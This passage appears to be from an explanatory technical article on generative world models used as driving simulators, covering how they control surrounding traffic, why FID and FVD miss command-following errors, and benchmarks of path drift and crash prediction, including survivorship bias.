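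The second option is to use a separate traffic program. AlpaSim supports one, which updates the boxes before OmniDreams generates the images. *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic simulator, DriveArena, that works similarly. This gives the tester an exact record of where every vehicle went. But the test is only as good as the traffic program. If its drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, a policy that cuts in recklessly will look safe.

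Wayve announced its latest model, GAIA-4, in August 2026. According to Seo and colleagues, selected road users in the simulation can respond to the car being tested while the rest of the scene follows the recording. This keeps most of the scene close to a real event, but the tester has to choose in advance which ones can react.

The third option is to let the world model move the other road users itself. NVIDIA tried this on a small scale with OmniDreams. The engineers wanted to put unusual objects, such as animals, on the road by editing the first image. The standard model handled this badly because the image showed an object that had no box in the drawing. They therefore trained a variant with boxes for moving road users removed at random, so that the network had to predict from the images where things would go next. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* shows sample images of inserted objects moving plausibly,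 but gives no measurements for this variant.

BirdDreams, which researchers at NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST published in November 2026, applies the idea to all the surrounding traffic. Seo and colleagues started from a version of OmniDreams that takes no maps or boxes. In a related version that takes a road map but no vehicle boxes, cars sometimes vanished or made implausible manoeuvres at complex junctions. It is hard to learn how vehicles move from camera video, because cars hide one another and the same shift in the image can mean a small movement nearby or a large one far away.

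To fix this, the team had the model generate two videos at once, the usual view from the front camera and a plain overhead drawing of the same scene. The drawing covers an area 69 metres on each side, with the ego vehicle in the middle. In it, cars don't hide each other and the scale is the same everywhere. Each video is generated by its own network, and the two networks exchange information at every step. The overhead network can supply a car's position, and the camera network can supply details that the drawing leaves out, such as the colour of a traffic light.

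The program also uses the overhead drawing to show the model where the ego vehicle should go. It moves the latest drawing to match the commanded path. If the car is to go ten metres forward, everything in the drawing slides back by about 69 pixels, and if the car is to turn, the drawing rotates around it. The adjusted drawing shows what the scene would look like if nothing else moved. The model receives it as a hint and generates the rest, including how the other vehicles respond.

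In one of the published examples, the ego vehicle cuts into a lane and the car behind slows down. In another, a crossing car stops because the ego vehicle keeps going. These are selected examples, so the team also ran an experiment with 25 people. Each person watched 15 pairs of videos and chose the one in which the surrounding vehicles behaved more realistically. One video in each pair came from BirdDreams and the other from the version of OmniDreams that takes a road map but no vehicle boxes. Both models received the same map, and the ego vehicle followed the same path in both videos, which differed from the recorded path.

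The viewers preferred BirdDreams in 57 per cent of the comparisons and OmniDreams in 24 per cent, and rated the two about equal in the remaining 19 per cent. They also listed what was wrong with the video they rejected.

| Fault | OmniDreams without boxes | BirdDreams |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion | 27% | 9% |
| Unnatural driving | 24% | 6% |
| No appropriate reaction | 19% | 11% |

The percentages are shares of all 375 comparisons, but viewers listed faults only for the video they rejected. BirdDreams lost less often, so it had far fewer chances to be marked down. Viewers noted a missing reaction in nearly half of the cases where BirdDreams lost, compared with a third of those where OmniDreams lost. The experiment gives good evidence that vehicles in BirdDreams move more believably, but much weaker evidence that they react better, and reactions matter more for testing.

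The viewers also judged only how the videos looked. Checking whether the reactions are right would require comparing them with those of real drivers, for example in how hard and how soon they brake when a car cuts in. Yu and colleagues kept replayed traffic partly because there were no robust criteria for this.

Giving the world model control of the traffic also makes the result depend on chance. Seo and colleagues ran a scene several times with the same starting image, road and path for the ego vehicle. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. The ego vehicle collided with another car in one run but not in another.

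Real traffic varies too, so this variation isn't necessarily a flaw. But a tester can't judge from a single run whether a manoeuvre is safe, and would have to run the scene many times and report how often it ended in a collision. Even that figure would be meaningful only if the model produced careful and careless drivers about as often as they occur on the road. The BirdDreams experiments didn't measure this. In those experiments, the car also followed preset paths and wasn't controlled by a driving policy.

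### What other simulators take in and produce

Wayve's GAIA models have become more controllable. GAIA-1 took only speed, curvature and text as input, and the model determined where the other vehicles went. In *GAIA-2*, Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025) added 3D boxes for other road users and labels for country, weather, speed limit, lane types and traffic light states. They randomly withheld parts of this information during training, so a tester can leave out, for example, which way a car is facing, and the model will fill it in.

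GAIA-2 has 8.4 billion parameters and generates video for up to five cameras, which is practical partly because it encodes video much more compactly than GAIA-1. GAIA-1 used 576 tokens for a single frame, whereas GAIA-2 uses 420 lists of 64 numbers for eight frames from one camera. Unlike GAIA-1's tokens, which came from a fixed vocabulary, these numbers can take any value, and Russell and colleagues write that this change made motion smoother. But *ZYT-World* classifies GAIA-2 as a model that generates a full clip at a time, so a policy would have to wait for the end of each clip before it could respond, as with the two-way version of OmniDreams.

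By the end of 2025 Wayve was offering the next version, GAIA-3, for testing, as James (2025) reported in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*. Wayve intends GAIA-3 for validation, but whether its results can support that use depends on how well they match results from the road.

Waymo's model produces lidar data as well as camera images. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and Waymo's cars rely on it, so a simulator that generated only images would leave out part of what the driving software needs. Waymo built the model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Those videos contain no lidar, so Waymo trained the model further to turn what it had learned from them into the 3D points that Waymo's sensors would record.

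Waymo can use its generative model to simulate a car meeting an elephant or a lion, but such scenes are the hardest to check. Waymo says they include situations its fleet has never observed, so it has no lidar recordings of its own to compare them with. It has published videos and interactive 3D views as evidence, but no measurements of how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar. Waymo also mentions billions of miles of simulated driving but doesn't say how many came from this model.

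Google DeepMind has since released a successor to Genie 3, which *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes as a real-time model with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human motion. These features could all be useful in a driving simulator, but a general model still has to learn to simulate a particular car's cameras and lidar before it can test that car's software.

ZYT-World reproduces the exact camera set of a production car, which has three cameras with ordinary lenses and four fisheye cameras that each cover more than 180 degrees. Most systems in the team's comparison generate only ordinary views, often at one shared resolution. Driving software that normally uses fisheye images might perform worse on such views simply because they differ from its usual input.

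The boxes and traffic lights that ZYT-World trains on come from the software that runs in the cars, not from human labellers. This makes it easy to add more data, but the software misses some objects and reports others that aren't there. *ZYT-World* therefore stresses that the model has to tolerate errors in its conditioning. Too much tolerance would be a problem for a tester, because a model that has learned to ignore false boxes might also leave out a pedestrian that the tester added on purpose.

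*X-World 1.6* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, gives one of the more detailed accounts of how to control traffic lights. A light is tiny in the image, and it can change colour within the four frames that a single latent code covers. If the model averaged those frames, red and green would blend. The paper describes a separate part of the network that keeps the light's state for each frame and acts only on the area of the image where the light stands. The tester specifies the lights and the paths of the other vehicles separately and has to make sure that they agree, or the other cars will drive through red lights. OmniDreams's drawings show traffic lights in grey, so they seem to fix a light's position but not its colour.

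X-World also addresses the problem of a simulator forgetting details of a place, such as a shopfront. Besides the usual controls, it can take a record of a real place as a cloud of 3D points, a reconstruction made with Gaussian splatting, or a set of photographs. Each kind of record needs its own version of the model. The engineers first remove moving vehicles from the reconstruction, because a car that passed during the recording would otherwise become part of the scenery. They then train the model on about a million examples in which the reference video follows one path and the target video follows another. This teaches the model to use the record even when the tested car takes a different route. The model fills any gaps in the record with invented detail.

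The ZYT team trained its memory on nearly a million similar pairs, but it acknowledges that the remembered views are renderings from a reconstruction during training and real images in use. Xiaomi's model reconstructs the scene in 3D from several cameras in a single pass, then renders it from each new position to guide the generator. All three methods bring back some of the limits of reconstruction, since the guide becomes less useful as the car moves away from what the cameras recorded.

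*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* supports one to seven cameras, the widest range of these systems, and covers robots as well as cars. Its training data also include deliberately dangerous driving. To create these data, the engineers took routes in CARLA and disturbed either the ego vehicle or a car next to it, keeping the map, weather and other traffic the same. This gave the model examples of collisions and of cars leaving the road, which are rare in ordinary recordings.

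| System | What steers it | Output | Movement of other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-1 | Speed, curvature, text | One camera | Generated by the model |
| GAIA-2 | Speed, curvature, boxes, scene labels | Up to five cameras | Boxes, with gaps filled by the model |
| OmniDreams | Drawn map and boxes, text | One or four cameras | Recording or traffic program |
| BirdDreams | Ego path, optional road map | One camera and an overhead drawing | Generated by the model |
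| Waymo World Model | Driving actions, scene layout, text | Cameras and lidar | Set through the scene layout |
| X-World 1.6 | Ego motion, vehicles, lanes, lights, text, record of a place | Seven cameras | Paths set by the tester |
| ZYT-World | Ego motion, boxes, lights, record of a place | Seven cameras, four of them fisheye | Boxes |
| Xiaomi 2.0 | Camera position, actions, layout, 3D scene | One to seven cameras | Boxes in the layout |

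Most of these systems can follow boxes that specify where other cars should appear. In a closed-loop test, those cars will react to the policy only if whatever moves the boxes takes the policy's latest action into account. With GAIA-2 or X-World, a tester could move the boxes with a traffic program or replay a recording, and the images might look equally convincing either way. To interpret a simulated collision, a reader therefore needs to know what was moving the other car.

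## Does the simulated car go where it is told, and for how long?

A generative simulator can fail to move the car along the commanded path even when every frame looks like a real street. The driving policy may then correct for an error the simulator introduced, or miss one of its own.

Developers have mostly measured how realistic the images look. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) compares more than a dozen driving video models on nuScenes using only two scores, FID and FVD, and neither measures whether the simulated car follows its commands.

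### What FID and FVD compare

Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Fréchet video distance (FVD) does the same with clips. In both cases, a network trained earlier on a different task turns each image or clip into a long list of numbers, called features. A program then calculates the average of each feature over the whole set and how the features vary together. With μ for the averages and Σ for the table of variances and covariances, the distance between the real set r and the generated set g is:

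d² = |μᵣ − μ₉|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½), where the subscript 9 stands for g

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term grows when the two sets have different averages, and the second grows when they vary by different amounts.

An example with one feature shows why the Fréchet distance can't detect whether a model follows commands. With one feature, the distance is the squared difference between the averages of the real and generated clips, plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Suppose the feature is +1 for a left turn and −1 for a right turn, and half of the real clips turn each way. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Now suppose a model, given the same mix of commands, generates a right turn for every left command and a left turn for every right command. Its clips also have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the distance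 is 0, a perfect score, even though every turn is wrong.

A model that always drove straight on would have a distance of 1, so the score is sensitive to a wrong mix of manoeuvres. *Vista* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) makes some use of this by sorting clips into four groups (forward, left, right and stop) and calculating FVD within each group. This would expose the model that swaps left and right, but not one that swaps a gentle right turn with a sharp one.

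### Recovering the path from the video

To check directly whether the simulated car followed a command, a tester has to estimate the camera's path from the generated video and compare it with the path given to the model. Gao and colleagues trained a network to make this estimate. They gave Vista, their front-camera model, paths that human drivers had taken, and measured how far the estimated paths differed from them over two seconds.

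On nuScenes, the average difference was 0.84 metres for Vista's videos and 0.38 metres for the real ones, which is the estimator's own error. But the past frames helped Vista a lot. With no command, the difference fell from 3.79 metres with one past frame to 1.82 metres with three. Three frames show the car's speed and acceleration, and a human driver usually carries on in much the same way. The test therefore measures how well Vista continues a recorded drive, which is easier than following a new command.

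*ACT-Bench* (Arai, Ishihara and colleagues, 2024) tests the models with new commands. It pairs short nuScenes clips with paths taken from other recordings, 2,286 pairs in all, so the same street can come with a left curve in one test and a stop in another. A model continues each clip for about four seconds, and an estimator then estimates the car's manoeuvre and path.

The benchmark has two main measures. The manoeuvre match is the share of clips in which the recovered manoeuvre is the commanded one. The path error is the distance between the commanded and the recovered position, averaged over all the points on the path:

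path error = (1/T) × Σ |commanded position at t − recovered position at t|

Here T is the number of points. The error at the last point alone is the endpoint error.

When Arai and colleagues tested the estimator on real clips, it identified the manoeuvre correctly 94 per cent of the time, with an average path error of 0.81 metres. Other researchers later measured an error of 0.77 metres. The error is nearly the same for every manoeuvre, including 0.76 metres when the car is standing still, so the estimator can't resolve small movements. A general-purpose method for tracking camera motion had an error of only 0.06 metres on stationary clips, but averaged 7.5 metres overall. The estimator may be less accurate on generated video, where the geometry can be wrong.

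Vista matched the commanded manoeuvre in 31 per cent of clips, and its simulated car often went nearly straight on when it should have followed a curve. Terra, a model that Arai and colleagues built with a design similar to GAIA-1's, matched the command in 44 per cent.

Part of the difference may come from how often each model accepts a command. Terra takes a new path at every frame, but Vista takes one for each round of 22 frames. In one example, Vista drove nearly straight through the first round and then jerked to the right when the second began. If a driving policy were connected to such a model, its new steering commands would have no effect for about two seconds at a time.

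### Vista and Epona

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) used the same estimator to compare Vista with Epona, the 2025 model that generates the road and plans a path from one shared network. The comparison used 400 of the benchmark's clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
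| FVD with features more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Manoeuvre match | 33% | 54% |
| Path error | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Drives ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Growth of path error | 1.06 m/s | 0.53 m/s |

Vista has better video scores than Epona, but Epona follows commands better on every measure. Vista's lead in FVD is only about 5 per cent and might reverse with another sample of clips, but its lead in the motion-sensitive version of FVD is much larger. A developer who chose a simulator by either score would pick Vista, even though its car strays twice as far from the commanded path as Epona's.

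Both models matched the commanded manoeuvre more often than the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing among eight, so they clearly respond to commands. Epona was nearly perfect on curves and at constant speed. Both models were poor at starting and stopping, which is a serious weakness in a simulator used to test whether a car stops in time.

The 3-metre endpoint test comes from DrivingGen, a 2026 benchmark that adds measures of motion to the usual video scores. It also applies the Fréchet distance to the paths instead of the images, and Epona did slightly better on this measure, at 2.59 against 2.72. But the measure still compares two whole sets of paths, so a model could swap its left and right turns without worsening its score.

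Oefinger and colleagues also measured how the error grows. They cut every path off after its first h seconds and averaged the path error over all 400 clips. The error grew roughly in a straight line, and they took half the width of an American lane, 1.8 metres, as the limit:

Vista: 1.8 m ÷ 1.06 m/s ≈ 1.7 s

Epona: 1.8 m ÷ 0.53 m/s ≈ 3.4 s

The team set the published limits, 1.6 and 3.2 seconds, at the last measured times when the error was below 1.8 metres. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car covers about 22 metres in 1.6 seconds and 44 metres in 3.2 seconds.

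These limits are generous because the path error is an average over the whole path so far. If the error grows steadily from zero, the current error is twice that average. When Vista reaches its limit at 1.6 seconds, or Epona at 3.2 seconds, the car would then be about 3.4 metres from where it should be, which is nearly a full lane. The ACT-Bench results for Vista fit this calculation, with an average path error of 4.50 metres and an endpoint error of 8.66 metres.

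Some of the error is along the road, because the generated car goes too fast or too slowly. A car that is 3 metres behind its commanded position can still be in the middle of its lane. That may not matter much in a test of overtaking, but it could decide the result when the test is whether the car stops before a crossing.

The study's figures also don't describe the best simulators of 2026, because both models are open and were one to two years old when the study came out. For Vista, the team scored videos that Arai and colleagues had released, in which the model received a command only once per round. For Epona, the team generated new videos and had to calculate the heading that Epona takes as input from the direction of the path. The models also differ in design, size and training data, so the comparison can't explain why Epona did better.

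The estimator's error of 0.77 metres is more than 40 per cent of the 1.8-metre limit, so the exact times are uncertain. However, the 2.2-metre gap between the models' path errors is too large for the estimator's error to explain. The models also ranked in the same order when the team raised the limit to 3 metres, with Vista lasting 2.8 seconds and Epona staying within the limit for the whole test.

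### Results for newer models

Epona does not lead in every test. *VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 video models, including Vista and Epona, on synthetic clips of manoeuvres such as emergency braking and changing lanes. CARLA produced the images, and CarSim, a vehicle engineering program, calculated how the vehicle would respond. The clips cover every combination of five vehicles, four levels of road grip, three manoeuvres, four speeds, 14 scenes and three kinds of lighting. Before testing, the team trained 11 of the models further on these clips.

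This time Epona had the better FVD, at 599 against 772, and Vista had the smaller path error, at 4.2 metres against 5.8. Oefinger and colleagues found the reverse on both measures. In each study, the model with the better FVD was worse at following the path, but which model that was depended on the data and the training. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's action-following results from one paper will hold for another camera or another kind of road.

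Across all 12 models, image quality was only weakly related to realistic motion. LTX-Video 2.5, a general video generator, had both the best FVD and the smallest path error, 1.7 metres. DrivingWorld ranked among the worst for image quality but first overall for vehicle motion. The general models received a written description of the manoeuvre instead of a path, so LTX-Video's low path error suggests that the path was fairly easy to guess with so few manoeuvres.

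VehDyn also includes a check that needs no commanded path. A car's tyres limit how hard it can brake and turn at the same moment:

√(braking² + sideways acceleration²) ≤ grip × 9.8 m/s²

The reference clips stayed within this limit in 90 per cent of frames rather than the expected 100, presumably because of errors in recovering the motion from video. DrivingWorld scored 69 per cent and Epona 39. Epona responded in the right direction when the grip or speed changed, but often by more than real tyres would allow.

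This kind of error could change the outcome of a safety test. By the standard formula, a car braking from 50 kilometres per hour needs about 12 metres to stop if the coefficient of friction is 0.8 and about 25 metres if it is 0.4. If the generated car stops in 12 metres on a wet road where the coefficient should be 0.4, a policy that brakes too late could pass.

The VehDyn results also show a weakness in one of DrivingGen's scores, which rewards smooth speed and acceleration. Five of the 12 models scored higher on it than the reference clips did. Emergency braking is abrupt, so a model can score higher by making it more gradual.

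VehDyn's clips show the test vehicle from outside, with no other traffic interacting with it, so they provide little evidence of how these models would perform from a windscreen camera on a busy street.

Seo and colleagues report that BirdDreams follows commanded paths more closely than earlier open driving models on both nuScenes and an NVIDIA dataset. They note that video models often fail to reproduce subtle steering even when given the path in metres. To address this, the program shifts BirdDreams' overhead drawing along the commanded path and gives it to the model as a hint.

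But the hint is based on the model's own last output rather than a real map, so if that output puts the kerb in the wrong place, the next hint repeats the mistake. Seo and colleagues reduce this risk by training the model on imperfect versions of its own earlier output.

For OmniDreams, AlpaSim keeps a record of the car's position outside the model and redraws the lanes for every chunk. A small error in one chunk doesn't have to carry over to the next, because the new drawing shows where the lanes should be. Vista and Epona have no such record, so their drift rates can't be applied to OmniDreams.

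NVIDIA checked whether the images match the drawings by running existing detection software on generated clips. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports a lane-detection score of 0.83 and a vehicle-detection score of 0.40 for the final model, where 1 is perfect. It doesn't report the detectors' scores on the real clips, so it is hard to tell how many errors come from OmniDreams and how many from the detectors.

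The checks show that FVD can change a lot while the layout stays about the same. The faster decoder nearly doubled OmniDreams's FVD but lowered the lane score only from 0.83 to 0.81 and the vehicle score from 0.40 to 0.38.

*ZYT-World* compared a slow model, which used 40 denoising steps, with a two-step version. The two-step version had a better FVD, 102.5 compared with 116.6. But when the team ran the same object detector on the generated videos and the matching real ones, agreement between the two fell from 0.71 for the slow model to 0.57 for the fast one. As a set, the fast model's videos were more typical of real driving, but they more often had the wrong objects or had them in the wrong places.

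The ZYT team illustrates path control with an example in which the car turns left, goes straight on or turns right from the same junction. These paths differ too much to show whether the model would get a half-metre correction right.

### Image quality over 20 seconds

The ACT-Bench drives last about four seconds, but NVIDIA's closed-loop tests last 20 seconds. Over 20 seconds, small flaws accumulate and make the images worse.

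NVIDIA measured this by cutting 20-second drives into four windows and comparing each window with the same set of real videos. The table gives the FVD for two versions of OmniDreams. One learned only from a teacher model trained on short clips, and the other then also learned from a teacher trained on longer clips.

| Part of the drive | Short-clip teacher only | With long-clip teacher |
|---|---|---|
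| 0–5 s | 109.3 | 95.5 |
| 5–10 s | 183.0 | 151.0 |
| 10–15 s | 258.3 | 202.5 |
| 15–20 s | 409.2 | 268.4 |

The longer training helps, cutting FVD in the last window by about a third. But FVD still nearly triples over the drive, rising by 56, 52 and then 66 from one window to the next, with no sign of leveling off. NVIDIA writes that the model keeps decent quality even after minutes. That may be true to the eye, but measured by FVD, quality declines substantially within 20 seconds.

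OmniDreams's short memory causes part of the remaining decline. Once a drive runs longer than the training clips, the version with weaker training starts to shift objects and change their appearance. The long-clip teacher reduces these faults.

The decline makes the same hazard a different test early and late in a drive. If a pedestrian steps out after 3 seconds, the policy receives images close to the ones it was trained on, but after 18 seconds, a failure could come from either the policy or the degraded images. Placing the hazard early helps, but some faults, such as a slow drift out of the lane, only appear after a long drive.

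These figures don't show whether the car still goes where it is told after 20 seconds, because FVD can't measure that. A drive could in principle keep the lanes in the right place while the buildings behind them blur. The ZYT team shows two 30-second drives in which the lanes and lighting look stable, but says a larger study of long drives still needs to be done.

### Actions that human drivers rarely take

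All the results so far come from ordinary manoeuvres. A faulty driving policy may make unusual ones, and a world model's training data contains few examples of what happens then.

A driving world model learns from recordings in which human drivers chose the actions. It can estimate what follows an action reasonably well if drivers often took that action in that kind of situation. If they hardly ever did, the model has to extrapolate. Oefinger and colleagues call this the *action-coverage gap*. They connect it with an older problem in machine learning, called off-policy evaluation, which is how to judge one policy using data that another policy produced. Such estimates are reliable only where the two policies overlap. In symbols, for every situation o and action a:

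if the tested policy may choose a in o, human drivers must also have chosen a in o often enough

The combination of action and situation matters more than the action alone. Recordings contain plenty of strong acceleration, for example on motorway slip roads, and plenty of queues of stopped cars, but almost no strong acceleration towards such a queue. A policy that has failed to detect the queue might do this, so the model's prediction is least supported by data when the fault appears.

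Adding more driving of the same kind fills this gap very slowly. The ZYT team started with fleet recordings that were mostly of cruising, dry weather and daylight, and removed many of the common cases. Even then, nearly half of the navigation actions were straight driving, less than 1 per cent of the data came from speeds above 86 kilometres per hour, and left turns were about twice as common as right turns. Wrong actions in dangerous situations must be far rarer than any of these.

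ACT-Bench doesn't measure the gap either. Its commanded paths come from recorded driving and start at a speed within 10 kilometres per hour of the car's speed in the clip. Arai and colleagues also removed clips in which something ahead could interfere with the manoeuvre. Epona's 3.2-second result therefore applies to normal driving with nothing in the way, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for a car heading towards a lorry.

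A model can go wrong when something is in the ego vehicle's way. In one of their examples, the ego vehicle was following another car and received a command to slow down and stop. In the generated video, the car in front also stopped, although it had received no such command.

This probably happens because people who brake behind another car are usually doing so in response to that car braking. The two events go together in the recordings, so a model can learn to predict that the car ahead is braking when the ego vehicle brakes, even though on a real street the car ahead would drive on.

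In a test, this could hide two opposite faults. If a policy brakes for no reason, the generated car ahead may brake too, making the decision look sensible. If a policy fails to brake when it should, the model may treat the lack of braking as evidence that the road is clear and generate the car ahead moving away, in which case the test would miss a collision.

OmniDreams avoids this mistake when the other car's position comes from a recording or a traffic program, since the ego vehicle's command can't move that car's box. But the gap in training data still affects the images. Human drivers seldom end up on the pavement or a metre from a crash barrier at speed, so the model has little real video from those viewpoints to learn from.

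One remedy is to add the missing actions to the training data, as Xiaomi did by disturbing vehicles in CARLA until some of them crashed. The model's predictions in those cases then depend on CARLA. Another remedy is to detect when a test has left the range of the data. Oefinger and colleagues require this in their five-level scheme for accepting simulated results, but their experiments didn't include such a detector.

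Gao and colleagues had Vista predict the same future several times from different random noise and measured how much the predictions varied. On 1,500 cases from Waymo's public recordings, which Vista had not trained on, the predictions varied more the further the commanded path was from the human driver's.

Gao and colleagues used this variation to score driving, with less variation counting as better. That would be a poor way to judge a driving policy, because an unusual action, such as an emergency swerve around a child, may be right. The score could be more useful as a warning that the simulator's output is unreliable. But the experiment tested only whether variation rises with distance from human driving, not whether it rises when the generated video is wrong. A model trained on thousands of near misses and hardly any crashes could generate the same narrow escape every time, so variation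 would be low even when the video should show a crash.

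## Does the model show a crash when a crash would happen?

A world model learns from recordings what follows a dangerous moment. Nearly all recorded dangerous moments end safely, because the drivers who collect the data usually brake or swerve in time. If a van pulls out in front of the car in a thousand clips and never hits it, nothing in those clips trains the model to predict a collision. The resulting tendency to generate safe endings is called *survivorship bias*.

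The bias can appear even when the ego vehicle does something ordinary, such as holding its speed, so it is broader than the action-coverage gap. In a test it favours bad policies, because a policy that ignores the van may finish the generated drive without crashing, just like one that brakes for it.

### One hundred real accidents

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measured the bias with videos of real accidents. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison chose 100 scenes from MM-AU, a public collection of dashcam accident videos. In each scene, the vehicle with the camera was involved in the crash. The team ran each world model from four starting points, about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before the impact. Each time, the model received a single frame and the path the camera vehicle took, but nothing about what other road users would do, and generated one clip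 of 25 frames. The team then labelled the clips as crash or no crash in random order, without seeing which model had generated each one.

The share of these clips that contain a crash is the model's *collision recall*. Half a second before impact, recall was 9 per cent for Vista and 12 per cent for GEM, another open driving model. The team's own model, also trained on accident videos, reached 86 per cent. With 100 scenes, the margin of error puts that figure between about 78 and 92 per cent, so chance can't explain the gap.

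Vista and GEM had even lower recall from the earlier starting points, but those results are harder to judge. Two seconds before impact, someone can often still prevent the crash, so a good model should show it in only some possible futures. Half a second before impact, a car at 50 kilometres per hour is about 7 metres from the collision, and few possible futures avoid the crash.

The 86 per cent figure probably overstates how well the corrected model predicts crashes, because the recorded path may reveal the outcome. The model receives the path as four positions, for frames 5, 10, 15 and 20 after the first. The paper's timing details imply about six frames per second, so the earliest position comes roughly 0.8 seconds into the clip. In the half-second test, all four positions therefore come after the impact. If the path stops abruptly or shifts sideways, a model trained on accidents can infer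 a collision from it. A driving policy's plan contains no such evidence because it is made before the event.

### How the generated drives avoid the crash

The Wisconsin team sorted the missed crashes from the half-second test into four groups. In the largest group, for both Vista and GEM, the ego vehicle left the path it had been given, for example by slowing or stopping before the conflict. In another large group, either the other vehicle matched the ego vehicle's speed, so the gap never closed, or the scene froze or became incoherent. These two groups made up nearly two-thirds of each model's 100 scenes. In the remaining misses, the other road user changed speed or direction, or faded out of view.

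In one accident, a side collision with a van crossing the road, Vista made the van disappear and GEM stopped the ego vehicle. In a rear-end collision, Vista kept the car in front at a constant distance, while GEM made it accelerate away. The corrected model showed a crash in both cases.

Survivorship bias is a plausible explanation for these results, but other weaknesses probably contributed. The action-following tests showed that models also often leave the commanded path in ordinary driving. In the VehDyn tests of emergency braking, Wang and colleagues measured a typical speed error of 3.7 metres per second for Vista and 3.2 for GEM, compared with 0.9 for the reference video. An error of 3.7 metres per second is about 13 kilometres per hour, enough to determine whether a car stops in time. A model that follows paths badly will miss many crashes even if it has no bias towards safe outcomes,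 because most wrong paths also miss the other car. The team did not report how often the same models leave the path in safe clips, so the two causes cannot be separated.

Vista was also at a disadvantage because it received only one starting frame, and it follows a drive much better with three. With only one, keeping the other car at a constant distance may be a reasonable guess. The corrected model also received one frame, but it had trained on exactly that task.

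Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A tester can detect that the ego vehicle stopped by itself by comparing its commanded path with the generated one. A vanishing van breaks the physical plausibility rules in *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for driving world models. Its human raters mark a clip down if objects appear, disappear or teleport without cause, or pass through each other. But a lead car that smoothly keeps its distance breaks none of these rules, so only a comparison with what really happened would show the mistake.

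In a simulator such as OmniDreams, a vanishing van could instead cause a crash, because its box would still be on the road. The Wisconsin study didn't include this kind of simulator.

### Adding accidents to the training data

The corrected model is called the *neutral world model* because the team wanted it to favour neither safe nor dangerous endings. It starts from Stable Video Diffusion, the public video generator that Vista was also built on. The team trained it on 7,700 ordinary clips from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, of which 6,194 show crashes and the rest show normal driving before anything went wrong. Because most of the data showed cars driving straight or standing still, the team repeated clips with turns five times. After that, 41 per cent of the training examples were crash clips.

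The team also changed what counts as a large error. A video model normally learns to reduce its average error over the whole image. A pedestrian fills a small part of the image, so the model can get the pedestrian badly wrong and still score well on the road, buildings and sky. The new formula gives more weight to the places where there are road users:

loss = average of λ × Σ W × (predicted code − true code)²

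W = 1 + q × A

The sum runs over every position in the latent code, and λ depends on how much noise the model has to remove. The term A is large where a road user's box affects the code. The program calculates A by encoding one video that shows only the areas inside the boxes and another that is entirely black, squaring the difference between the two codes, and scaling the result. The switch q is 1 when the model has boxes for that frame and 0 otherwise. Every position has a weight of at least 1, so the model still has to learn the background.

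During training, the team often withheld the boxes after some point in the clip so that the model would learn to predict movement by itself. In the accident test, the model received no boxes.

Gao and colleagues had already used a similar weighting to train Vista, giving extra weight to regions where the predicted motion differed from the real motion, mostly moving vehicles and the roadside. Vista still showed only 9 of the 100 crashes, which suggests that accident videos matter more than the weighting. But the Wisconsin team didn't train a version without accident videos, and tested the new weighting only for its effect on how well road users followed prescribed boxes, so their results don't show how much each change contributed to the 86 per cent. Their model's familiarity with other MM-AU videos probably helped too.

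A model trained on thousands of crashes may show crashes where none would happen. The team measured how often this occurs, the *false collision rate*, by running the models on 50 safe clips from MM-AU and 100 from nuScenes.

| Model | Collision recall, 0.5 s before impact | False crashes, safe MM-AU clips | False crashes, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | At most 1% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | At most 1% |
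| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% | At most 1% |

The neutral model generated a false crash in four of 50 clips (8 per cent), so it doesn't generate a crash whenever it is given dashcam footage. But with so few clips, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 per cent. Vista and GEM generated one false crash each, so the difference between the models could be chance. The neutral model's ordinary driving videos scored as well as or better than those of the other two on the usual measures, including FID and FVD.

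These safe clips were also easy. The MM-AU clips come from the earliest part of each video, before anything unusual happened. A near miss is harder, because half a second beforehand it may look just like a crash about to happen. Near misses are probably scarce in MM-AU, because its videos were chosen for ending in an accident. Ordinary driving logs have the opposite bias, and a model trained on both could learn that calm scenes stay calm and dangerous ones end in a crash. The false collision rate may be much higher than 8 per cent for near misses, which are the cases a safety test most needs to get right.

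### Choosing between two paths

The team next tested whether the generated crashes help to choose a better action. For each possible path, a world model generated a clip, and a program detected the road users in it and estimated how close they came to the ego vehicle. The program then scored the path:

score = S × (5 × safety margin + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each quantity in brackets lies between 0 and 1. S is 1 if nobody comes within half a metre of the ego vehicle. If somebody does, S is at most one half, and the earlier this happens, the lower S is. Progress normally rewards moving forward, but rewards slowing down if the world model shows a conflict when the car drives on.

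In each of 200 NAVSIM scenes, two driving policies each proposed a path. One path was good, with a NAVSIM score above 0.9, and the other was bad, with a score below 0.2. The paths chosen with the neutral model averaged 0.783, and those chosen with Vista averaged 0.637. Always picking the better path would have averaged 0.959. These averages imply that the neutral model picked the good path in about 80% of scenes and Vista in about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

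The last experiment used a real van and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. In February and March 2026, a human driver approached at about 7 to 14 kilometres per hour while someone pulled the dummy across the road. The six trials included runs with and without snow, and the dummy crossed either in front of a parked vehicle or from behind it. The team picked ten frames from each trial, five before the crossing and five during it. At each frame, the program chose between driving on and braking, and its choice counted as correct if it matched what the human driver did.

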